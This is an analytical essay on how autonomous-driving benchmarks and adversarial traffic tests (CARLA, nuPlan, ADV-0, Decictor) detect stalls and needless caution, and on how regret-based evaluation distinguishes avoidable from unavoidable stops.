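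Version 2.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard added a penalty for scenarios that can block the ego vehicle indefinitely. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the simulator clears the way after four minutes and the agent's score is multiplied by 0.7, the same factor as for running a red light. Agents must also maintain a minimum speed. The CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard*, which uses the same rules, explains that the simulator compares the ego vehicle's speed with that of nearby vehicles. This check can detect a car that crawls without stopping.

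The score itself created an incentive to stop. In these versions it was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for every infraction. Take an agent that has driven half its route cleanly and expects to hit two vehicles in the other half, at a factor of 0.6 each:

$$50\times1=50\qquad\text{against}\qquad100\times0.6^2=36$$

Under version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard, an agent could score higher by ending its run partway through the route. CARLA said in its announcement of version 2.1 that entrants had learned to do this on purpose, and it changed the infraction score, effective March 2025. The *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* still combine route completion with an infraction penalty, but because of the change, the scores are not comparable with those from version 2.0.

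### How far off the path is too far

CARLA's 30-metre deviation check can catch a missed turn, but a car can drive very badly without failing it. When Sahu and colleagues blurred every camera image, Interfuser drove on average 5 metres from the centre of its lane and did 45 per cent of its driving outside the lanes of its route. It still passed the check, though the run failed for other reasons, including two collisions and a permanent block.

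DriveFuzz reports a failure as soon as the ego vehicle leaves its lane improperly. BehAVExplor reports one only if the ego touches a forbidden line, so a swerve into a neighbouring lane in the same direction would not count. In ADV-0's cut-in example, the lane rules might or might not register the swerve, depending on how far the ego went, so the loss of progress that followed is the more reliable sign.

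Distance from the lane centre is also a poor measure of whether the car is going the right way. Li and colleagues found that LMDrive, an agent built on a language model, sometimes took a different road at a junction from the one it had been told to take. It could do this while staying in the middle of its lane.

### A test that separates caution from danger

To find needless waiting, Li and colleagues work out in advance when the ego has room to go. In their merging test, the ego must give way to a car approaching on the main road, and a stationary vehicle stands beyond the merge. The ego can safely go first if

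$$T\le\frac{x_a}{v_{\max}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad B\le x_f$$

$T$ is the time the ego needs to reach the merge, $x_a$ is the other car's distance from the merge, and $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit. $B$ is the ego's braking distance once it reaches the merge, and $x_f$ is the distance to the stationary vehicle. By varying $x_a$ and $x_f$, the test can record whether the ego goes when it should wait or waits when it could go.

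Apollo had the lowest rate of unsafe merges among the eight driving systems tested, at 0.8 per cent of test cases, compared with 31.5 per cent for the worst system. It was also the only system that waited when it clearly had room, which it did in 12.7 per cent of cases. A crash-centred test would have ranked Apollo first and missed this unnecessary waiting, its main weakness.

The failures were more complete in lane changes. Autoware, MILE and Transfuser made no progress from any starting position, however much room they had, and the results table lists LMDrive with them. Each system was tested from only two to four starting positions, so these results show that the failure exists but don't give a useful estimate of how often it happens.

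### Progress and comfort in newer benchmarks

Several widely used benchmarks now score progress continuously instead of only checking whether a car exceeds a time limit. nuPlan, from the self-driving company Motional, places a planner in 15-second scenes from recorded traffic and compares its progress with the human driver's. A planner that covers less than 20 per cent of the human's distance scores zero for the scene, as it would for causing a crash with another vehicle. Above that limit, progress counts for 5 parts in 16 of a weighted average and comfort for 2. Braking harder than about 4 metres per second squared fails the comfort check, whereas DriveFuzz counts braking as hard only from about 5.9.

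NAVSIM scores a planned path over only four seconds, and other traffic doesn't react to it. Its second version gives progress a weight of 5 out of 16, and lane keeping and two comfort checks 2 each. One of the comfort checks compares successive plans and deducts points when the plan changes abruptly.

Bench2Drive tests complete driving agents on CARLA routes, typically about 150 metres long, that cover 44 kinds of interaction. An agent succeeds on a route only if it arrives in time without an infraction. The benchmark separately measures the agent's speed relative to surrounding traffic and how smoothly it drives.

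Comfort rightly carries a small weight in these scores, but besides reflecting the passengers' experience, it can help reveal encounters that other measures miss. If the ego vehicle brakes hard and then recovers, it may lose too little progress for anyone to notice, and the braking may be the only trace of the encounter.

### Would a five-second hesitation count?

If the ego vehicle stops for five seconds on a clear road and then drives on normally, whether the stop counts as a stall depends almost entirely on the test.

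| Test | What counts against the ego | Does the pause register? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash count | Contact | No |
| DriveFuzz | 60 seconds without moving | No |
| BehAVExplor | Ending more than 1 m from the destination | Only if the run ends before the ego arrives |
| CARLA 1.0 | 180 seconds without action, or exceeding the time limit | Only if time was already short |
| CARLA 2.0 | Also a four-minute block or low speed compared with traffic | Possibly, through the speed check |
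| nuPlan | Less progress than the human driver | Yes, at a cost of about 10 points in 100 |
| NAVSIM | Little progress along a four-second path | Yes, if the planned path stays put while a safe path could advance |
| Bench2Drive | Late arrival or low speed compared with traffic | Yes, in the speed measure |

The nuPlan figure is for a scene in which the human drives at a steady speed throughout. A five-second pause leaves the planner with two-thirds of the human's distance, and losing a third of the progress term lowers the score by $\frac13\times\frac5{16}$, or about 0.10. The NAVSIM score drops more because the pause fills its whole window. A car that would have moved off in the fifth second therefore gets the same NAVSIM score as one that would have stayed stopped.

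A stall monitor with a limit of 60 or 180 seconds would never trigger in the ADV-0 experiments, because the recorded scenes last only nine seconds. A researcher would have to detect stalls there by measuring progress or route completion against a stated minimum.

Shorter time limits produce false alarms. Five seconds is an ordinary wait at a busy junction, so a test that reported every such pause would flag many cases of correct driving. A time limit alone cannot show whether a particular stop was justified.

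### Stalls on public roads

Robotaxis also stall in real traffic without being attacked. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and in the streets around them. Some blocked other traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm this. The power cut caused so many requests at once that replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

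Waymo also reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of the fleet's decisions at these junctions may have been fine. The trouble came from many cars depending on the same remote staff at once, which a simulation of one ego car and one hostile car would not reproduce. A crash count would not have detected the problem, and neither would a stall test that ran each car separately with instant replies from staff.

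US federal reporting also misses some stalls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's standing order on automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes, including those in which the automated vehicle touched nothing but may have contributed to someone else's collision. The order therefore covers a robotaxi that stops abruptly and causes a pile-up behind it, but not one that blocks a junction for half an hour without contributing to a crash. California's rules also cover vehicles that become immobilised, so the state's records can include a half-hour stop that is absent from the federal crash data.

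A fleet with a good crash record can also drive in ways that would worry a regulator. According to Waymo's published safety analyses, its driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Suppose a car from a fleet with such a record drives into a construction closure and tries to get around police cars holding back traffic. If it hits nothing, the fleet's crash rate does not rise, but a regulator would have good reason to step in.

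In the same case, measuring deviation from a planned route can miss the error, because a car that drives into closed lanes may be following its route exactly, even though it should leave the route.

### Why crashes still come first

Crashes kill and injure people, while most stalls only delay them. CARLA's older scoring reflects this difference: hitting a pedestrian halves the score, while being blocked for four minutes reduces it by less than a third. Stalls can become dangerous. Kim and colleagues give the example of a car that stops in the middle of an intersection and is hit by other cars. But most stalls don't end that way, so a developer with limited time should usually fix a collision bug first.

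A crash is also much easier to define than a stall. Researchers will nearly always agree on whether the ego hit something, but they may well disagree on whether it stalled, because a car that stands still for 90 seconds fails DriveFuzz's test and passes CARLA's. A company could report fewer stalls by choosing a longer limit, without changing how its cars drive.

The strongest practical reason for counting crashes is that police and insurers have recorded human crashes for decades, and Waymo could not compare its cars with human drivers without those records. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how often human drivers hesitate at a clear junction or miss a turn. For now, a stall rate can show whether one fleet is improving, or which of two driving agents does better in the same simulator, but not whether the fleet or either agent is better than a human driver.

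Tests can still count stalls, but these problems are a reason to report them separately, with the time limit and the excluded stops stated, rather than only as part of a combined score. A combined score can encourage stopping. Competitors in CARLA stopped the car when the expected crash penalty exceeded the points available on the rest of the route.

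## When a stall is the driving agent's fault

Anyone counting stalls in a test has to decide which ones the driving agent could have avoided. Stopping is probably the right response when a reckless driver turns across the agent's path, and no policy can get past a lorry that has jackknifed across the whole road. The agent gets a low return in both cases, although it has done nothing wrong.

This is the main objection to treating a return-minimising attack as a search for defects. Nie and colleagues define a critical event as any attacking trajectory that brings the ego's return down to a threshold or below it:

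$$\mathcal{E}=\{Y : J(\pi,Y)\le\epsilon\}$$

Here $Y$ is the attacker's trajectory, $J(\pi,Y)$ is policy $\pi$'s return against it, and $\epsilon$ is the threshold. The definition does not depend on what return a better driver would have earned.

### Two scenes with the same return

On the same 60-metre route, the ego gets one point per metre, 10 points for arriving and a penalty of 10 for a crash. It sets off at 36 km/h, stops after 20 metres and stays there until the nine-second scene ends, so its return is 20.

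The ego would get a return of 20 in either of two scenes. In the first, a lorry blocks every lane just beyond the 20-metre mark. In the second, a car crosses the ego's path at that spot and is gone four seconds into the run, but the ego waits on the clear road for the remaining five seconds.

Regret tells them apart. It is the gap between the best return that any policy could have earned in a scene $s$ and the return that the ego earned:

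$$\text{Regret}(\pi,s)=\max_{\pi'}G(\pi',s)-G(\pi,s)$$

Behind the lorry, no policy can get a return above 20, so the ego's regret is zero. On the road that clears, a better policy could have arrived and got a return of 67, so the regret is 47. An attacker that minimises return ranks the two scenes equally, because the ego's return is 20 in both. If it could block the road at 5 metres, it would do that instead, because the return would fall to 5, even though the regret would again be zero.

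A blocked road can still show that the ego drives badly. If the ego hits the lorry, it earns 10 instead of 20, so its regret is 10.

The ego's failure to restart accounts for only some of the 47 points it lost. At the acceleration calculated for Apollo in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024), a car covers 20 metres in five seconds from a standstill. An ego with the same limits that moved off as soon as the road cleared would have reached 40 metres and earned 40 points.

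To arrive in time, the ego would have had to slow down early and still be moving when the other car left. Starting at 5 metres per second, Apollo covers 40 metres in 4.6 seconds, more than the 37 metres that remained. The ego lost 20 points by failing to restart and the other 27 by coming to a complete stop. A careful driver could not have known exactly when the road would clear, so only the 20-point loss is clearly the ego's fault.

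Faults in the reward also distort regret. If the only way past the 20-metre mark leads to a crash at 45 metres, the ADV-0 reward gives that crash 35 points. An ego that sensibly waits at the mark earns 20, so it has a regret of 15. Anyone who uses this reward to assign blame should compare the ego only with policies that avoid a crash.

### Searching for regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) built regret into the search for difficult situations in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, PAIRED, uses an adversary and two other agents, the protagonist and the antagonist. The adversary sets the parameters $\theta$ of an environment, and both agents then make several attempts in it. The adversary's aim is to maximise the difference between their payoffs:

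$$G(\pi^A,\theta)-G(\pi^P,\theta)$$

Here $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's policy and $\pi^P$ is the protagonist's. The antagonist's policy is used in place of the best possible policy, so the difference between the two agents' returns approximates the protagonist's regret, which the protagonist learns to reduce. If the adversary builds a wall that neither agent can pass, both earn the same return and the adversary gains nothing. It gains more from an environment that the antagonist can handle but the protagonist cannot.

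The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist drives. On the road that clears after four seconds, an antagonist that restarts at once gets a return of 40, so PAIRED would estimate a regret of 20. If the antagonist also freezes, the estimate is zero and PAIRED does not detect the stall.

Chung and colleagues (2024) used regret to guide a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into data, in designing environments. Nie and colleagues cite both methods as related work but use the return as their attack signal, with the traffic prior to keep the attacks plausible. They also report a "regret" of 2.3 points in one experiment, but this measures the attacker's mistakes. On average, the trajectory chosen by the proxy score gave the driving agent a return 2.3 points higher than the lowest among the 32 candidates.

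The best achievable return is hard to estimate in traffic. In principle, the estimate requires an optimal policy for each scene, and training one for each of hundreds of recorded scenes would take a lot of compute. The estimate also depends on how other drivers react to the ego and on how much information the ideal driver is allowed to have. A planner given every car's future movements can use gaps that a sensible driver would not risk.

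The return a real policy earns in a scene is a lower limit on the best possible return there. If one policy earns 67 and the ego earns 20, the ego's regret is at least 47. If every policy gets stuck, the road may be blocked, or the policies may share the same weakness.

Two methods from 2026 replace the best return with a simpler test of whether a scene is solvable. Cui and colleagues require that the ego can avoid a crash. This test does not separate the two scenes above, because an ego can avoid hitting a stationary lorry by waiting behind it forever. Mei and colleagues require their expert driver to complete a given share of the route, which would separate the scenes if that share is more than a third. But their expert knows the traffic in advance, so an ordinary driver may still be unable to solve a scene that passes their test.

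### Changing a scene without changing the best path

A test can avoid estimating the best return by starting from a scene where the best path is known. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Decictor*, a tool for finding poor path choices. They start with a scene where they have confirmed by hand that Apollo takes the best path, then add, remove or replace vehicles and traffic cones.

The additions must not interfere with that path. For each two-second interval, Decictor works out where a new vehicle could move and excludes the space the ego or another vehicle occupies during that time. To check the method, Cheng and colleagues replayed the ego's original path in the changed scenes and found that it was still drivable in 97.9 per cent of them.

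Decictor then lets Apollo drive through the changed scene and compares the two paths. It divides the map into squares 2 metres wide and calculates

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|C_0\cap C_1|}{|C_0\cup C_1|}$$

where $C_0$ is the set of squares on the original path and $C_1$ is the set on the new one. If the overlap is 0.6 or less, the tool reports a non-optimal decision. Otherwise, it may modify the scene further, favouring scenes in which the ego's position, speed, acceleration and heading differ most from the original run.

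Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on six driving tasks, including turns, a U-turn and lane following. They also adapted several existing tools to the same simulator and applied the same path comparison to the tools' results. The table gives the number of scenes found across the six tasks, averaged over ten four-hour repetitions. A scene counts as confirmed only if every author who reviewed it agreed that the new path was worse.

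| Search method | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Decictor's changes, chosen at random | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| BehAVExplor | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| DriveFuzz | 15.6 | 5.2 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 9.7 | 3.3 |

Even random changes that left the original path free exposed more poor paths than the tools designed to find safety failures. When Cheng and colleagues removed that restriction from Decictor, the number of scenes it reported fell to 25.8.

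The reviewers confirmed about three in five of Decictor's reports, including every report for lane following but only about one in five for leaving a road. A known good path therefore does not always show that Apollo is at fault, because Apollo may have found another path that is just as good.

Apollo's most common mistakes were overestimating how far an obstacle affected its lane (29 per cent of cases) and misjudging the space between obstacles on either side (28 per cent). In one scene, two obstacles near a junction exit made it treat a 3.5-metre lane as impassable for a car 2.1 metres wide. This resembles the oversized safety buffers that Wan and colleagues found with their planning invariants.

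Decictor finds detours, but it discards runs in which the ego vehicle crashes or fails to finish, including complete stalls, because other tools already detect those failures. With a small change, it could also find stalls where the vehicle had a known way through. It would keep a run that times out only if replaying the original path showed that the road was free.

Comparing paths alone could not detect these stalls. An ego that stops after 70 per cent of its path has an overlap of 0.7, which is enough to pass, and one that pauses for a minute and then arrives covers the same squares as it would have without the pause.

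Decictor also cannot reproduce the typical ADV-0 attack, because the vehicles it adds must keep out of the ego's way. It tests whether the ego reacts to traffic it could ignore. Checking whether the ego restarts after braking correctly for a cut-in requires a different test.

### Safe caution and safe progress

Li and colleagues' 2024 study tested four open-source driving systems: Apollo, Autoware, and the built-in autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators.

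The merging test is set up like the one in their 2025 study, but the condition for going first also leaves the arriving car room to brake:

$$B(v_l)+v_l\,T\le x_a\qquad\text{and}\qquad B(v_m)\le x_f$$

$B$ now gives the braking distance from any speed, $v_l$ is the speed limit, and $v_m$ is the ego's speed at the merge. As before, $T$ is the ego's time to the merge, and $x_a$ and $x_f$ are the distances from the merge to the arriving car and to the vehicle ahead.

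Suppose Apollo approaches at 15 metres per second and is 31.7 metres from the merge, just far enough away to stop. If it accelerates, it reaches the merge in about two seconds. A car arriving at the 80 km/h limit travels 44 metres in that time and needs another 59.5 metres to brake, so Apollo has room if the car starts at least 103.3 metres away. Apollo also needs 40.1 metres of free road beyond the merge.

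The test oracle records whether the ego waited safely, went safely, broke a rule or crashed. It has a separate verdict for an ego that stalls partway through a manoeuvre and blocks the arriving car.

Apollo did this repeatedly when changing lanes at 15 metres per second. When the arriving car was 320 metres behind, Apollo got stuck in every test where the vehicle ahead was 35 to 185 metres away. By the same kind of calculation, gaps of 79.5 metres behind and 31.7 metres ahead would have been enough. These stalls are hard to excuse because the arriving car had not forced Apollo to stop.

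Li and colleagues also use a rule that doesn't require the best possible policy. If the ego can go safely with a certain amount of room, it should also be able to go safely with more:

$$(x_a',x_f')\ge(x_a,x_f)\ \text{and safe progress at}\ (x_a,x_f)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{safe progress at}\ (x_a',x_f')$$

They call this rule rationality. An ego that goes when the arriving car is 70 metres away but waits when the car is 120 metres away has broken the rule, and its decision to go at 70 metres shows that it didn't need to wait at 120.

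Apollo did almost exactly this in the merge at 15 metres per second. It usually went first when the arriving car was 65 to 85 metres away, and it always waited when the car was 90 to 150 metres away. At 160 metres or more, it went first again unless a vehicle stood right at the merge.

Apollo may not be entirely to blame for this pattern. It stopped at the edge of the main road in both the near and the middle range. When the arriving car started further away, it had time to move sideways within its lane and pass, but when it started closer it did not, so it stopped and let Apollo go. The difference in outcome therefore came partly from the arriving car's behaviour, which a cleaner test would keep fixed.

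Waiting is not always safe either. In one set of merges from a standstill, the arriving car began 90 metres away, well beyond the 59.5 metres that Apollo needed. Apollo waited, and a test that rewarded caution would have scored it well up to that point. It then pulled out just as the car reached the merge and hit the car in the side.

Li and colleagues tested merges, lane changes and two kinds of junction. They made the software deterministic so that the results would be repeatable, and for Apollo this meant switching off multithreading, which lets several parts of the program run at once. A car on the road might therefore behave in ways that these tests did not show.

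### Plausible traffic can still be unsolvable

ADV-0 answers the objection by keeping the attacker's behavior close to recorded traffic. Nie and colleagues want its attacks to represent "rare but plausible events, rather than out-of-domain anomalies". This constraint rules out a car that jumps sideways or drives through a wall, but ADV-0 does not check whether the ego has a way past the attacker.

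They measured plausibility with a realism penalty, which rises when a trajectory is physically implausible or looks unnatural. In the experiment with 20 scenes, the results were:

| How the attacker chooses | Realism penalty |
|---|---|
| At random from the traffic model | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| By proxy score | 11.4 ± 0.5 |
| By simulated return | 11.5 ± 0.6 |
| By collision only | 12.0 ± 0.6 |

Choosing by return made the traffic less realistic than choosing at random. It made the traffic more realistic than aiming only for collisions did, but that difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may be chance. The extra stalls and path deviations therefore do not seem to come from less realistic traffic than a collision-only attacker produces.

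The random trajectories came from the traffic model at each stage of ADV-0's training, so 9.8 is not the score of ordinary recorded driving. We cannot tell from these numbers how far any of the attacks are from how people drive.

Even a perfect realism score would not show whether a stall is the driving agent's fault. Cars break down in narrow streets, and lorries block junctions while they reverse. These movements are natural, and the ego can only wait. A return-minimising attacker may favour them because they hold up every policy. ADV-0's test procedure would pick such a movement if it had the lowest proxy score, regardless of its probability under the traffic model or whether a good driver could get past.

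Nie and colleagues do not report how many of the selected scenes were solvable. The 21 per cent non-collision failure rate may therefore include stops that any good driver would have made. The 7 per cent rate for random traffic does not rule this out, because the attacker may have added unsolvable scenes as well as difficult ones.

### Comparing policies in the same scenes

Blocked roads matter less when the aim is to compare two policies. If both drive through the same scene, the unknown best return cancels out:

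$$\text{Regret}(\pi_1,s)-\text{Regret}(\pi_2,s)=G(\pi_2,s)-G(\pi_1,s)$$

Suppose two egos drive through ten scenes, four of them blocked at 20 metres. Both get a return of 20 in each blocked scene. In the other six, one ego always arrives and gets 67 each time, while the other arrives three times and stalls at 20 metres three times. Their average returns are 48.2 and 34.1. The blocked scenes lower both averages and shrink the difference from 23.5 points to 14.1, but they do not change which ego has the higher average.

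The comparison is fair only if the scenes favour neither ego. ADV-0 normally tailors its attack to the ego under test. If a second ego does better against an attack designed for the first, the scene was solvable, but the second ego is not necessarily the better driver, since another attack might have stopped it. Researchers should therefore test both egos on the attacks designed for each, or on a separate set.

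Nie and colleagues could apply this to their 20 scenes by testing each of the 400 attacks chosen by proxy score against the egos from the other four training runs, at the same point in training. This would take 1,600 simulations, an eighth of the number they have already run. Whenever one ego stalled and another got through the same attack safely, they would know the stall was avoidable.

If all five egos stalled, the cause would remain uncertain, because they learned from the same reward and similar traffic and may share a flaw. Adding a rule-based driver or an expert like the one Mei and colleagues used would help. If that driver also failed, a person would have to judge from the scene whether there had been a way through.

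## Training a driving agent against return-minimising traffic

Once a test finds a stall the ego could have avoided, engineers can train the ego on the scene that caused it. In ADV-0, Nie and colleagues do this throughout training. They alternate between updating the attacker and the ego so each keeps adjusting to the other, as Pinto and colleagues did with their robots.

### The training loop

After every five updates of the ego, the attacker's traffic model generates 32 candidate trajectories in each of 32 recorded scenes. The proxy score estimates the ego's return against each candidate, using the ego's last five recorded paths in that scene. The preference update then makes the traffic model more likely to generate the low-scoring candidates.

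The ego then drives through a new selection of scenes. In each one, the model again generates 32 candidates, and ADV-0 picks candidate $k$ with probability

$$P(k)=\frac{\exp(-\hat J_k/0.1)}{\sum_j\exp(-\hat J_j/0.1)}$$

where $\hat J_k$ is its proxy score. The ego drives against that trajectory in the simulator, earns its ordinary reward and learns from the result. Its path from this run replaces the oldest of the five on record.

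The number 0.1 is a temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If the scores are in ordinary reward points, a candidate that scores one point lower than another is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked, so only candidates within a few tenths of a point of the lowest score have a realistic chance. Nie and colleagues got worse results with temperatures near zero, probably because the attacker overwhelmed the ego early in training. They also got worse results with a temperature of 5, which made the traffic barely hostile.

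### One pair of trajectories

The preference update learns from pairs of candidates in the same scene. In each pair, $Y_w$ is the trajectory that leaves the ego with the lower estimated return, and $Y_l$ is the other. The loss for a pair is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\mathcal G_\psi(Y_w)}{\mathcal G_{\text{ref}}(Y_w)}-\log\frac{\mathcal G_\psi(Y_l)}{\mathcal G_{\text{ref}}(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

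Here $\mathcal G_\psi$ is the probability of a trajectory under the attacker's current model, and $\mathcal G_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the frozen original model. The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is 0.05. Training lowers the loss by making $Y_w$ more likely and $Y_l$ less likely than under the original model. The method is a form of direct preference optimisation, which researchers developed to train language models on people's choices between two answers.

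Suppose one candidate would hit the ego's recorded path 30 metres into the 60-metre route and another would miss it. The first gets a proxy score of $30-10=20$ and the second gets 67 because the ego arrives, so the first is $Y_w$.

At the start of training, the current and original models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the model then doubles the probability of $Y_w$ and halves that of $Y_l$, the bracket becomes $\log 4$, or 1.386. Multiplied by 0.05, this gives 0.069, and the loss falls only to 0.659. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, the bracket would have to be about 44, which means the odds of $Y_w$ against $Y_l$ would have to grow by a factor of about $10^{19}$. The loss therefore keeps pushing the model to change long after it has moved away from ordinary traffic. In practice, the very small learning rate and the limited number of updates probably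 keep the model near the original.

The loss does not depend on the size of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 6 points has the same influence as one of 47. This makes wrong labels harmful. When two candidates differ by more than 5 points in simulated return, the proxy score ranks them correctly about 80 per cent of the time, and it presumably does worse on closer pairs. Nie and colleagues therefore keep only pairs whose scores differ by more than 5 points. They also require the trajectories to be more than 2 metres apart, so that the model learns from different manoeuvres instead of tiny variations on one.

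The margin and distance filters both help a little. Without the margin, about 7.6 pairs per scene remain and the trained egos average a return of 44.9. With a margin of 5, about 4 pairs remain and the return is 46.1. With a margin of 8, 2.5 pairs remain and the return is 45.6. Lowering the distance from 2 metres to 1 reduces the return to 45.7.

### Why old labels go wrong

As the ego improves, a harmful trajectory can become harmless. Suppose the ego learns to slow down early for the first car in the example, lets it pass and still arrives, so that trajectory now scores 67. The other car, which used to miss, may now meet the slower ego at 40 metres and score 30. The correct label has reversed, and a model trained on the old one would learn to generate traffic the ego can already handle.

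ADV-0 avoids this by generating and labelling new pairs at each attacker update. The labels still lag a little, because the five recorded paths for a scene can go back over nearly a fifth of the training. A million training steps contain at least 11,000 runs of nine seconds or less, or about 28 for each of the 400 training scenes.

Nie and colleagues used TD3, one of their six learning algorithms, to test how much new labels help. They built one set of pairs against the untrained ego and trained the attacker on it for as long as in ADV-0. They then froze the attacker while the ego learned.

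| Training of the ego (TD3) | Route completion | Crashes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 67.2% | 34.4% | 42.7 |
| ADV-0 without the preference update | 69.0% | 31.4% | 44.4 |
| Pairs labelled once | 71.8% | 37.8% | 43.1 |
| Pairs relabelled throughout | 74.3% | 25.5% | 48.6 |

The egos trained against the frozen attacker crashed more often than those trained without an attacker. They also completed more of their routes, so the attacker had evidently not made them drive too cautiously. Both the labels and the attacker stayed fixed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, and Nie and colleagues do not report the spread between seeds. But the difference in crashes is large and supports their view that an attacker has to adapt as the ego changes.

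### Results across six learning algorithms

In the main comparison, Nie and colleagues trained egos on 400 scenes with each of the six algorithms and tested them on 100 other scenes. They tested the egos against the recorded traffic and against attacks by ADV-0, CAT, a learned attacker called SAGE and the hand-written interception rule. The table averages over all algorithms and kinds of traffic. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds, averaged in the same way.

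| Training of the ego | Route completion | Crashes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADV-0 | 71.0% ± 1.2 | 24.0% ± 2.4 | 46.1 ± 1.3 |
| ADV-0 without the preference update | 68.3% ± 2.0 | 25.8% ± 3.1 | 42.7 ± 2.0 |
| CAT | 67.6% ± 1.8 | 27.9% ± 3.2 | 42.3 ± 1.5 |
| Hand-written interception | 65.0% ± 3.4 | 28.7% ± 1.9 | 40.1 ± 2.5 |
| Recorded traffic only | 64.4% ± 3.7 | 32.0% ± 3.6 | 38.7 ± 2.0 |

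Full ADV-0 did best on every measure, even against attackers that other egos had trained with. Its egos crashed in 22 per cent of runs against the hand-written rule, compared with 28 per cent for egos trained on that rule.

The effect of the preference update varied widely between algorithms. It raised the return by 7.9 points for PPO-Lag, a version of PPO that limits safety violations, but by only 1.0 for ordinary PPO. The crash rate fell by 5.9 percentage points for TD3, which accounted for more than half of the average reduction, and by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points for the other five algorithms. The experiment with old labels used TD3, so its results might be weaker with other algorithms.

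The ADV-0 traffic in this comparison also seems to be the milder version, from before the preference update, because the returns match those Nie and colleagues report separately for that version. Against the stronger attacker, the return dropped from 44.6 to 43.5 for egos trained with the full method and from 41.0 to 39.0 for egos trained without the update, so the full method still had the higher return.

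### Selecting by return and training on return

Without the preference update, ADV-0 differs from CAT mainly in selecting trajectories by return instead of collision. Comparing egos trained with the two methods therefore tests the effect of the selection objective while keeping the supply of trajectories the same.

The choice made little difference. The return rose by 0.4 points and the crash rate fell by 2.1 percentage points, both within the spread between seeds. Selecting by return raised the return with four of the six algorithms and lowered it with the other two.

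A second experiment keeps the preference update but changes the score used to label its pairs. The table also includes the version without the update for comparison.

| Labels for the preference update | Return | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No preference update | 42.7 | 25.8% |
| Collisions only | 42.8 | 27.0% |
| Progress and collisions | 45.0 | 25.4% |
| Full proxy score | 46.1 | 24.0% |
| Simulated return | 46.3 | 23.7% |

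The preference update gave no improvement when its labels covered only collisions. Adding progress to the labels gained 2.2 points, and adding the rest of the proxy score (arrival and leaving the road) gained another 1.1. The choice of objective therefore matters much more when it is used to update the traffic model than when it only selects among an ordinary model's trajectories, where it makes almost no difference. This fits the earlier evidence that an ordinary model generates few trajectories that lower the return without a crash.

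Part of the gap may exist because the attacker's labels were finer, not because it learned to cause stalls. A label based only on collisions cannot rank two trajectories that both hit the ego or both miss it, so it gives the model less to learn from. A label based on progress can separate an early crash from a late one. Nie and colleagues could test this explanation by labelling pairs with the time of the collision, which is finer but still ignores every other kind of failure.

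*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that an adversary should aim directly at safety-critical events to expose the most serious weaknesses, rather than target the driving reward, which also covers efficiency and comfort. This is sensible for a developer who cares only about crashes. In the ADV-0 experiment, however, egos trained with return labels crashed less often than those trained with collision labels, so the broader objective did not make them less safe. *Robust Driving Control* studies adversaries that disturb the agent's inputs, and the best objective may well be different for those.

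### Smoother driving and the question of pace

Nie and colleagues also tested trained egos in dangerous or unusual scenes that they picked from another 500 recordings. No attacker was present, and the other vehicles reacted to the ego. The table shows results averaged over four categories of scene.

| Training of the ego | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Near misses | Time when only very hard braking would avoid a crash |
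|---|---|---|---|
| Full ADV-0 | 1.65 | 63% | 34% |
| CAT | 1.88 | 83% | 45% |
| Hand-written interception | 2.13 | 74% | 49% |
| Recorded traffic only | 2.78 | 90% | 70% |

"Very hard" means more than 6 metres per second squared. The main reward has no comfort term, so the lower jerk is a by-product, probably of reacting earlier. It is welcome because passengers feel it in every encounter, not just those that would have ended badly.

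This test cannot distinguish smooth driving from timid driving because it does not measure progress. A car that stops early and waits has almost no jerk and rarely needs to brake hard. The near-miss figure also excludes collisions, so a crash lowers it just as a safe pass does. The four categories appear to contain only 16 to 37 scenes each.

The results for the two path planners are more direct evidence about pace. Fine-tuning with ADV-0 cut PlanTF's crash rate from 36 to 26 per cent and SMART's from 40 to 31 per cent, and both completed more of their routes. The components of their planning score changed as follows.

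| Part of the planning score | PlanTF before | PlanTF after | SMART before | SMART after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 14.17 | 16.45 | 13.20 | 15.10 |
| Collision penalty | 2.85 | 0.89 | 3.61 | 1.75 |
| Discomfort penalty | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.26 | 0.92 |
| Speed penalty | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The speed penalty, which grows as the car's speed moves away from 10 metres per second, worsened by 19 per cent for PlanTF and 8 per cent for SMART. Nie and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the planners choose more conservative speeds for safety.

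I doubt that the planners simply slowed down, because their planned progress rose by 16 and 14 per cent. If the score adds up ten steps a second, PlanTF's average planned speed rose from about 7.8 to 9.0 metres per second, closer to the target. A higher speed penalty would then mean speeds varied more, perhaps with slow plans near other cars and fast ones on open road. The increases in the speed penalties are also smaller than the penalties' standard deviations, so they may be due to chance.

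### Can caution make stalls easier to provoke?

Nie and colleagues report route completion, crashes, return and safety cost for the trained egos, but not the most relevant measure, which is how often those egos fail without a collision. They also do not report separate results for the fully trained egos in their 20-scene experiment. We therefore do not know whether training against ADV-0 makes an ego harder or easier to stall.

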